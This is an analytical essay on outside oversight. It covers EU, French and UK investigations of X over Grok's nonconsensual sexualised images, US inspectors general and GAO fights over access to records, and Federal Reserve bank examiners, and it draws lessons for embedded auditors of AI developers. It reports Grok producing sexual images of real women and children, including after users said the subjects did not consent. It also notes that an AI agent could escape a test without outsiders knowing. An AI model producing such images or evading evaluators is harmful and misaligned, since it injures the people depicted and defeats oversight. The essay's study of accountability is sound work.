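xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Grok, which people can use by itself or through X, Musk's social network. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. At least 23,000 of the images were child sexual abuse material, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

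The Commission used the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It first ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reported. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), it was investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features and had sent the Commission a special risk report before launching them.

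Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X had already produced under the act and found that none mentioned Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. As its own assessor, X was free to leave out awkward subjects, and it appears to have narrowed the scope of its reports in this way.

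The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. In an earlier case, opened in December 2023, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. X eventually offered corrections, and the Commission approved its action plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). This suggests X will negotiate with the Commission, but slowly.

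Politics may slow the Grok case further. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best way forward when the Commission could enforce the existing ones more vigorously.

### The search in Paris

French prosecutors used the most forceful power of the three investigations. On 3 February 2026, police searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The Paris prosecutor's office had by then been investigating X for more than a year. It opened the case in January 2025 over complaints about biased algorithms, widened it in November 2025 to cover child sexual abuse images and the denial of crimes against humanity, and added sexual deepfakes in January 2026.

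Musk had denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) reports that X had also failed to give investigators basic subscriber information in several hate speech and antisemitism cases. After the search, prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended.

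Despite their absence, the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges in May and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. If they ignore this summons too, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). After sixteen months, the case had moved to a more serious stage of investigation but not yet to trial.

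The prosecutors have also disclosed that X replaced a child-protection tool called SAFER with its own system in 2025, and that the number of France-related reports X sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children fell by 81.4% between June and October that year. Both changes happened before the February search, and it is unclear whether prosecutors learned of either from compelled evidence. The center would have its own record of the reports, so investigators could have checked the fall without relying on X.

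In March, the prosecutor's office suggested to the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone might have deliberately orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. This is only a suspicion, but an inspector working cooperatively with a company would be very unlikely to ask about such a motive.

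### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, moved fastest. It contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain. X and xAI both answered on time. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

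X was more cooperative than its owner's public comments suggested. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship" and asked why it was "so fascist", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. But within days of the investigation opening, X told Ofcom about new measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the changes but continued investigating.

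In an October update, Ofcom said it had used its formal powers to gather extensive information about how X assessed risks, took complaints and moderated content. While doing so, it discovered that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X. X then fixed the problem, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and complaints. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law.

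UK law also has a gap. Ofcom said from the start that it could not investigate illegal images created in the standalone Grok service, because the act covers only some chatbots. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, nevertheless restricted that service in January to stop users making or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes. It later blocked users with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there.

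These measures were incomplete, at least at first. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent.

Ofcom was meanwhile trying a more cooperative approach to a separate problem. In May, X agreed to review user reports of illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The first data showed that X had met its targets, but Ofcom was still concerned about whether X was removing the illegal content. It planned to check X's figures against its own tests.

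### What compulsion obtained

Regulators got changes to the product much sooner than legal decisions. X first restricted the image feature on 8 January, one day before Ofcom's deadline and four days before Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom's threat may have helped, but X also faced public outrage and regulators in several other countries, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The changes extended to standalone Grok, even though Ofcom had acknowledged that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there.

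The clearest result of compulsory evidence-gathering is the age-check problem that Ofcom found by examining X's processes. X corrected it without waiting for a ruling. The Commission has at least ordered X to preserve its records. Ofcom has clearly also obtained many documents, and French police took material from the Paris offices, but neither the documents nor that material is public.

None of the three investigations has yet established that X or xAI broke the law over the Grok images. There has been less open obstruction than the public argument would suggest. Musk and Yaccarino did not attend the French interviews, but X and xAI answered Ofcom's questions on time and changed their products. This partial cooperation makes X a useful test of compulsory powers, but the case does not show what happens when a company refuses everything.

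The case is also only partly relevant to AI developers' internal safety practices. Grok's images were on a public website, so regulators knew about the harm before they asked X for anything. But when an agent escapes a test, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about. The public learned one of the most revealing facts about xAI's internal practices, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, from a Washington Post report on internal documents rather than from any of the three investigations.

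## US inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

The US federal government employs thousands of people to review its own agencies. An inspector general works inside one agency and reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created the modern system, which now has more than 70 such offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can review almost any federal agency. Each inspector general's office carries out inspections, audits and criminal investigations, so the record of these offices shows what each method is used for. Inspectors general and the GAO also have broad legal rights to see agency records, but agencies have recently refused to provide some of them.

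### Three sets of standards

Reviewers follow different professional standards for inspections, investigations and audits. CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, publishes the "Blue Book" for inspections and evaluations, and separate standards for investigations. GAO publishes the "Yellow Book" for audits. The latest revision of the Yellow Book, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit assesses how well a program works, whereas a financial audit checks whether its accounts are right.

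| | Blue Book (inspection) | Yellow Book (audit) | Investigation standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the findings | Enough to keep the risk of a wrong conclusion low | Good enough for a court to admit |
| Speed | Usually the fastest | Usually many months | Often years |
| Consequence | Recommendations | Recommendations, including challenges to specific spending | Prosecution, civil action, loss of government contracts or dismissal |

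The written standards for inspectors and auditors set nearly the same test for evidence. Both need enough evidence, of good enough quality, to give a reasonable basis for their findings. The main difference is that inspectors have more freedom to choose a method and decide when they have seen enough, while GAO's *Chapter 8* organises an audit around "audit risk", the chance that the auditors reach an improper or incomplete conclusion. CIGIE also tells inspectors to disturb the agency as little as possible, keep it informed, and recommend what it should achieve without dictating how.

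Investigators must gather evidence that will hold up in court. Under CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025), which took effect in October 2026, they must collect evidence lawfully and preserve the chain of custody, a record of who has held each item. They must also warn suspects of their rights and report evidence both for and against them. Some investigators carry guns, and their methods can include surveillance and undercover work. The new standards no longer require a formal written plan for investigations, though every inspection still needs one. The change makes sense because investigators often cannot predict which witnesses will matter months later.

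None of the three sets a general deadline. GAO took about ten months to review the effects of a senator's hold on military promotions, and a criminal case can take several years. An inspector general who cannot wait that long can publish something shorter. In February 2025, the inspector general for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) issued a five-page warning on aid oversight about three weeks after the government froze the funding.

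Unlike METR's work at Anthropic, an inspector general's inspection does not require the agency's invitation. It has the purpose of an inspection, but the inspector general has the same right of entry as in an investigative audit.

One case shows how audit and investigation complement each other. In late 2023, news reports described a toxic and sexualised workplace at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Its inspector general put auditors, investigators and lawyers on one team. The first part of their report made six recommendations about the agency's culture, including protection for employees who feared retaliation. The second part examined the conduct of five senior officials, none of whom still works there. If the team had produced only the first part, those officials might have stayed in charge of carrying out its recommendations.

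### Results

In fiscal year 2025, about 13,800 staff worked in these offices on a combined budget of roughly $3.9 billion, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2026). They published 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports and closed 15,916 investigations. Their cases led to 3,957 successful prosecutions and 1,332 successful civil actions. The government suspended or barred contractors and others from its business 3,804 times. Prosecutions were about 7% below the ten-year average, and civil actions about 6% above it.

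CIGIE also reports potential savings of $65.6 billion, or about $17 for every dollar spent. That figure is generous, because $45 billion of it comes from recommendations, which agencies may reject or carry out badly. The other $20.6 billion consists mainly of fines, settlements and repayments from investigations. Counting only that money gives a return of about $5 per dollar, and some of it has been ordered by courts but not yet paid. The total potential savings also vary widely from year to year, as recommendations to put funds to better use came to $74.6 billion in 2023 and $22.9 billion in 2025.

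The agency's response to an audit matters more than the size of the finding. When the tax inspector general identified $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund checks, it traced the problem to staff who had not properly verified callers' identities. The tax agency agreed with the recommendation, retrained employees and sent out alerts. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general had less success. It found $548 million in grant costs without adequate support and made four recommendations, but had agreed with the agency on how to handle only two of them.

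Four years after making a recommendation, GAO checks whether the agency has implemented it. In most years over the past decade, agencies had implemented about three-quarters of the recommendations. That is a good record for nonbinding advice, although an agency can implement a recommendation without solving the underlying problem. The record also comes from a period when most agencies cooperated. In April 2026 the White House sent agencies a directive that, according to transparency experts, could reduce their use of GAO's recommendations.

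Investigators are most useful when somebody has lied. In one case, a helicopter company and its executive deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The company had used unapproved parts, which resulted in serious injury or death. The Department of Transportation's inspector general investigated, and in June 2025 a court sentenced the executive to 34 years in prison. An inspector who relied on the company's paperwork could also have been deceived.

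### The right to see records

The Inspector General Act gives each inspector general a right to see all of its agency's records. Around 2010, lawyers at the Federal Bureau of Investigation began to argue that other laws protected some records, such as grand jury testimony and wiretaps, even from the Justice Department's own inspector general.

In July 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, largely agreed. It concluded that the words "all records" did not override the specific secrecy rules for grand jury, wiretap and credit information. The department could still share such material for some purposes, but the inspector general had no general right to it, so in practice officials under review could decide whether the inspector general qualified for an exception.

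Inspectors general took the dispute to Congress, and members of both parties supported them. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 reversed the opinion's main conclusion. An agency can now withhold records under another law only if that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

The other exception is that the heads of some departments may restrict access or stop a review to protect national security and similar interests. At the Department of Homeland Security, the secretary must explain such a decision in writing to the inspector general, who must then inform Congress and the president.

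The law is weaker on enforcement. An inspector general can subpoena documents from a contractor and ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but the act forbids using subpoenas to get documents from federal agencies. If an agency refuses to provide documents, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it. The inspector general can then tell Congress.

### Walker v. Cheney

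Unlike an inspector general, GAO can sue an agency for records under federal law. It must first send a written demand and wait 20 days, then report the refusal to Congress and the president and wait another 20 days. The president or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit over certain sensitive records.

David Walker, then head of GAO, used this power against Vice President Dick Cheney in February 2002. Cheney had led a task force on energy policy, and members of Congress wanted to know whom it had met. Walker had already dropped his request for minutes and notes, but he still wanted to know who attended the meetings, when they took place, what they covered and how much the task force cost.

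A federal judge dismissed *Walker v. Cheney* in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the information. He held that Walker lacked standing, the concrete injury a person needs to bring a case in federal court. Walker had lost nothing personally, and the harm to Congress was too general, especially since neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena or authorised the suit. GAO did not appeal.

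The decision came from a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, but it showed agencies that GAO might not be able to enforce its strongest right. In 2017 Congress passed a law that expressly authorises GAO to sue for the records it needs. This answers part of the judge's objection, but perhaps not all of it, because standing comes from the Constitution and Congress cannot create it by statute alone.

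### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed reason for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. By March 2026, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the dismissals, had counted 21 of them (Pasternak 2026, *Undoing Accountability*). Presidents Obama and Biden had each removed one inspector general.

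Some later removals closely followed criticism of an agency:

- Trump dismissed USAID's inspector general the day after the office published its five-page warning.
- René Rocque, the acting inspector general at the Department of Education, told Congress on 23 May 2025 that the department was refusing and delaying access to documents and staff. Trump removed her 12 days later.
- Joe Allen, who was doing the same job at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating when Trump dismissed him in November, according to media reports that Pasternak cites.

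Telling Congress is the main thing an inspector general can do when an agency refuses to hand over records, and two of these three lost their jobs while doing so or preparing to. The timing does not prove a motive, but other inspectors general will have noticed it.

Eight of the original 17 sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A month after her ruling, Trump dismissed Parisa Salehi, inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without the required notice or explanation. Salehi had chaired the committee that wrote the new investigation standards, which list denial of access to records as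 a threat to an investigator's independence.

The offices' combined staff also fell by about 12% between 2024 and 2026, and the Treasury Department's main office lost 30%. More than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant in October 2025. Six of the eight people whom Trump had appointed by January 2026 had earlier held political or policy jobs in his administrations. Reviewing a former boss is a clear example of the familiarity threat that CIGIE warns about, although a former adviser can still be a fair reviewer.

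### Homeland Security's databases

Joseph Cuffari, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told Congress in a letter on 2 March 2026 that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. The Senate had confirmed Cuffari during Trump's first term, and Trump had kept him on in 2025, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, released the letter with a list of 11 denials.

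In November 2025, the immigration enforcement agency cut off access to a database that Cuffari's auditors had used for about ten years. Two months earlier, the department had ended his investigators' standing access to a system with details of employees eligible to see secret information. The investigators then had to request access case by case, which could tip off suspects or their friends.

Other parts of the department offered data extracts instead of direct access. The airport security agency, for instance, supplied extracts from its passenger screening system, but Cuffari's staff could not check them against the system itself. METR and Redwood had a similar problem at OpenAI, where the company chose the first set of transcripts.

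The most serious denial affected a criminal investigation with national security implications. Cuffari's office asked for access to a counterintelligence database in April 2025. The department wanted conditions that would have revealed details of the case to people who might be connected to the suspects. In July it promised access if the director of national intelligence approved. Cuffari got that approval in September but still did not get access. The department also refused to carry out a routine security briefing that he needed for a review of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump.

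DHS disputed the accusation. Its top lawyer, James Percival, said Cuffari's office had to justify its requests more fully under a six-variable test, and warned against "fishing expeditions". Kristi Noem, then the secretary, denied blocking Cuffari's work and told Congress that he wanted "unfettered access to every single thing in the department". The concern is reasonable, because permanent access to a large database of personal information is more intrusive than a request for one file. But the 2016 law contains no such test, and Cuffari already gave the department the subject, scope and objective of each audit or inspection in writing.

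Noem could have used her national security power openly. Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026) reports that a department official stressed this power in February, and that the secretary had asked Cuffari for a list of all open cases so she could consider stopping some. Yet Cuffari had never received a written notice invoking the power. By refusing informally, the department withheld the records without having to give the reasons that a formal refusal would require.

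Cuffari had appealed to Noem in December and then gone to Congress. On 25 March, after Noem had left office, Welch and Blumenthal (2026) were still asking him how the obstruction might affect any inquiry into her approval of advertising contracts. The two senators could publicize the dispute, but as members of the minority party they could not issue a committee subpoena by themselves.

### Agencies that refused GAO

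GAO's managers told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues" over the previous year and a half. They named the White House budget office, the Small Business Administration and the departments of housing, commerce and education as especially uncooperative, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). Some agencies did not answer emails. Others claimed that GAO had no authority to ask because the request came from a committee's senior Democrat rather than its Republican chair, although GAO may work at the request of either party.

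The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau refused to cooperate with a GAO review for much of 2025, so GAO's analysts relied on publicly available court filings, official notices and press releases. They still published a report, but their legal right of access added little to it.

The Department of Health and Human Services partly cooperated with a GAO study of how DOGE, the cost-cutting team once led by Elon Musk, had gained access to sensitive government data. The department handed over much of what GAO wanted but withheld screenshots and a walk-through meeting that would have helped GAO check the rest, because it was concerned that the material might differ from what it had produced in lawsuits. The Washington Post's *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation into how DOGE* reports that GAO offered several ways to protect the information, and that about two hours later a department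 lawyer replied that the department's "position has not changed". The department said it had been responsive and would keep working with GAO.

GAO also met such resistance under Biden, when the Department of Education repeatedly delayed giving it information about problems with a new student aid form. GAO asked members of Congress to step in, and it eventually exposed errors that had reduced the number of applicants by 432,000. In the review of military promotions, GAO approached 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders, and none would talk to it.

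GAO does not count how many of its reviews run into access problems, so it is hard to measure how much worse access has become. Its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that staff were getting what they needed for most of their work. Managers still advised staff to consider narrowing requests to suit reluctant agencies, and to track missed deadlines so that supervisors or Congress could apply pressure. Narrowing requests may be the quickest way to finish a report, but it lets an agency with something to hide reduce the scope of a review by delaying.

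### What happened after a refusal

| Refusal | Reviewer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, 2010–2015 | Inspectors general went to Congress | Congress strengthened the law in 2016 |
| Cheney's task force, 2001–2002 | GAO sued | The court dismissed the case |
| Education Department under Biden | GAO went to Congress | GAO exposed the errors |
| Education Department, 2025 | The acting inspector general told Congress | Trump removed her |
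| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2025 | GAO used public records | GAO published a report on thinner evidence |
| Homeland Security, 2025–2026 | Cuffari went to the secretary, then Congress | Senators were still seeking answers in late March 2026 |
| Health department, 2026 | GAO offered confidentiality and went to Congress | The department had not moved by May |

A right of access depends on enforcement to be effective. Cuffari's right to records is about as broad as a legislature could make it, yet the officials who ignored it faced no automatic penalty. The FDA and the European Commission, by contrast, can penalise the refusal itself.

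Congress was the enforcer in both successful cases in the table. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and cut an agency's budget, but only if enough members want to. In 2016, both parties wanted inspectors general to have the records. A decade later, the president's party controlled Congress, and agencies could safely ignore a letter from the minority.

GAO's experience also shows that protecting an auditor's job does not guarantee access to records. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and only Congress, not the president, can remove them. Several agencies still refused to give GAO records. A law that protected AI auditors from dismissal would therefore also need to penalize developers that withheld their logs, and someone outside the company would have to be willing to impose the penalty.

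### Proposals for stronger inspectors general

The dismissals prompted a set of proposals in May 2026 from Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*. Lucy Lang is New York State's inspector general, so she has both experience and a personal stake. They suggest seven safeguards:

- Inspectors general and their first deputies would serve fixed terms that do not overlap with the term of whoever appoints them.
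- An executive could remove an inspector general only for cause and after notifying the legislature.
- Inspectors general would report regularly to someone outside the agency they review.
- A legislature would confirm both the inspector general and the first deputy.
- The confirmed deputy would take over if the top post became vacant and nobody filled it in time.
- The law would forbid removal as retaliation for lawful work.
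- A rule would prevent punitive budget cuts.

The deputy rule looks especially useful because it would make dismissing an inspector general less attractive. A president who did so could not leave the office without a confirmed leader or immediately install an ally as acting head.

The rules on removal are less certain to work. A judge found that Trump had broken the existing notice requirement but reinstated no one. A stricter rule would need a remedy that courts could apply quickly, such as automatic reinstatement until the case ends. A requirement to show cause for removing federal inspectors general might also be unconstitutional, depending on how the courts treat the president's power of dismissal. None of the seven safeguards directly penalises an agency for refusing records, so Cuffari could have had all of them and still been denied the database.

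Eichenthal and colleagues also want inspectors general to judge themselves by results instead of by the number of reports or arrests, which would be a real improvement on the $17 figure, though results are harder to count. They would like inspectors general to publish favorable findings too. In 2023, Chicago's inspector general audited the city's work with homeless encampments, using interviews and both announced and unannounced visits, and largely cleared the city of accusations that it was removing people improperly. Publishing such findings could make agencies less defensive, and a reviewer who sometimes reports success is more believable when reporting failure.

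### Public agencies and private companies

These bodies mostly review public agencies, which limits how far their experience applies to AI developers. Officials handle public money and records, and Cuffari argued that a federal agency has no privilege of its own to withhold records from federal criminal investigators. A private company has better legal grounds for resisting investigators than DHS did, because it has trade secrets, confidential legal advice and constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

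A company cannot dismiss a government investigator, but the president can dismiss most of the inspectors general at large departments. Congress provides no dedicated funding for 22 inspector general offices, including some that oversee regulators, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general has a separate budget. GAO depends on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting its budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut.

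Inspectors general have more power over private firms that do business with the government. They can enforce a subpoena against a contractor in court, and a contractor caught cheating can lose its federal work. That power would apply to an AI developer only where its dealings with the government were at issue. A developer could mislead the public about its internal testing without giving any inspector general a reason to investigate.

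## Resident bank examiners

Government examiners work year-round inside the largest US banks, which are private companies. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic compared METR's embedded team to these examiners, who try to catch risks before they reach the public. Dario Amodei had called bank supervision a precedent in September. Bank examiners work much like inspectors but also have the legal powers of investigative auditors.

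### How resident examination works

The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, is one of the most important of several agencies that examine US banks. Its Board in Washington sets policy, and twelve regional Reserve Banks do most of the examining. Each large bank the Fed supervises has a dedicated team of examiners. According to the New York Fed (2014), its teams had 12 to 40 people, it rotated staff regularly, and the law required banks to hand over any document it requested.

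Much of the job is what the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. Examiners meet managers on a regular schedule and read the bank's internal risk reports. They also examine single topics in depth, such as whether the bank could raise cash in a crisis. In a "horizontal" examination, they ask several banks the same questions, which makes a weak answer easier to spot. METR tried not to invite such comparisons in its report on four AI companies.

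If examiners find a problem, they can escalate in several ways:

- Matter requiring attention. This is a written finding that the bank has to fix. The more urgent version is a "matter requiring immediate attention".
- Lower rating. Examiners grade a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. A separate scale covers the parent companies of large banks. Poor ratings can limit a bank's freedom to buy other companies or enter new businesses.
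- Memorandum of understanding. The bank agrees in writing to a list of fixes. The Fed classes this as an informal action and does not normally publish it.
- Formal order. This is public and legally binding, and a bank that violates it can face fines. In 2018, for example, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance, and it lifted the cap only in 2025.

Everything short of a formal order is normally secret, and a bank generally may not reveal its own rating.

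### The case for secrecy

Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to be candid. A manager who reports a weakness to a resident examiner can expect a demand to fix it, but no immediate publicity. Examiners who see the bank every week may also notice a problem while it is still easy to fix.

Publishing accurate information about a bank can endanger it. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. An examiner who had made the same weaknesses public a year earlier might have set off the same run.

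The public mostly hears about supervision after a bank has failed. If examiners persuaded ten other banks to fix similar problems, there would be little public record of it. Statistical studies are therefore a useful complement to evidence from the famous failures.

### Does more supervision make banks safer?

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks among the five largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that rank lower in other districts. Each Reserve Bank gives the most attention to the largest banks in its own district, so a medium-sized bank gets more supervision in a district of small banks than in a district of very large ones. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

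Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983, a regulator of savings institutions moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its supervisory staff. Institutions in that district then took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere.

Both studies suggest that bank supervision works on average, which no one can yet show for embedded evaluation of AI developers. But they measure how much attention banks received, and neither isolates the effect of having resident examiners. That effect may also depend on the powers that back the examiners.

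### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

The Fed published a review of its own supervision that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review mainly blamed SVB's managers and board, but also concluded that examiners had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

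| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the Fed's large-bank program, and its team later grows from about 8 people to 20 |
| 2 November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on SVB's management of its cash needs, two of them urgent |
| 31 May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| 17 August 2022 | They lower SVB's ratings for the first time since at least 2017 |
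| 15 November 2022 | They find SVB's interest-rate models unreliable |
| Mid-February 2023 | Fed staff name SVB to the Board as a large firm with significant risks |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails, with a memorandum of understanding still in draft after more than seven months |

Examiners had identified serious weaknesses in SVB's cash management 16 months before the run, and they were already considering a lower rating that November. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that staff in Washington let them postpone the downgrade so that they could gather enough support for it. When the rating finally arrived, the covering letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later released, attributed the delay to new large-bank standards and a wish to understand root causes. Even then, examiners rated SVB's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as satisfactory.

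SVB could make its risks look smaller without obstructing anyone. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and managers responded partly by adopting less cautious assumptions. Earlier that year, they had responded to a breach of an interest-rate limit by changing the model's assumptions about deposits. Both the bank and its examiners called the liquidity shortfall "operational", although it violated a Fed regulation and should have triggered an urgent finding.

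The number of findings was also a poor guide to what mattered. About half of the 31 concerned technology, data or outside suppliers. A witness complained in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting". Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 addressed SVB's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. That seems too strong, since seven of the open findings dealt with liquidity or interest rates. But these mostly asked for better plans, limits and models, and SVB could have improved all of them on paper while keeping the same securities and depositors. Reviewers of AI developers could make this mistake too, for instance by asking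 for a better incident procedure when the problem is the test environment.

### Why the examiners waited

The Fed's 2023 review described a culture of seeking consensus and repeatedly asking for more evidence. Reserve Banks had formal authority to change ratings but in practice sought agreement from Washington. Staff also described pressure since 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

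Bowman wanted an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, and ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported in March that the Fed had hired a firm to do one. In September, she announced the preliminary findings of that firm, Starling Advisory Group. Starling concluded that examiners knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed the slow response on unclear authority and a "culture of risk aversion" in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Contrary to the 2023 review, it found that the 2018 deregulation had not caused the delays.

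Politics affects both accounts, since Barr had opposed much of the deregulation and Bowman favors a lighter approach. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the new review of trying to "rewrite history" and had earlier questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who ran Fed supervision from 2017 to 2021. The Fed had not released the full report when NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) covered the dispute, so outsiders could not check the review's reasoning. But the two reviews agree that examiners had the information and waited too long to act. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also noted that examiners had identified weaknesses but did not lower key ratings until August 2022.

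The Board staff who checked the examiners' work also missed the problem. In 2022, they rated the San Francisco Fed's large-bank supervision "Strong" and praised the SVB team's ability.

### The Beim report

The Fed had received a similar warning about its culture in 2009. After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim worked with officials at the New York Fed and had access to its staff.

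The resulting report described an institution too cautious to respond quickly to new problems. Many people believed that supervisors deferred too much to banks and therefore looked for problems less aggressively and followed up less forcefully. Examiners were afraid to speak up. Findings went through rounds of internal compromise, which often softened the language and the demands on the bank.

One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, according to ProPublica's account, republished by PropertyCasualty360 (2014). He refused, and said that they offered no argument and were simply embarrassed.

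The report is good evidence of how staff saw their workplace, but it could not measure how often deference changed a finding. The New York Fed says it included the report's recommendations in a reform that began in 2011, with more senior team leaders, larger teams and more specialists.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, during that reform, and examined legal and compliance matters at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but senior colleagues disagreed. ProPublica reported that Segarra secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings between November 2011 and May 2012. The New York Fed dismissed her after less than seven months.

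Segarra sued in 2013, alleging that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change her finding. The lawsuit also alleged, Newsday reported, that two officials worried about the financial harm a lower rating would do to Goldman. ThinkAdvisor's *‘Regulatory Capture’ by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014) describes one recording in which the head of the Fed's Goldman team tells her that the Fed has lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

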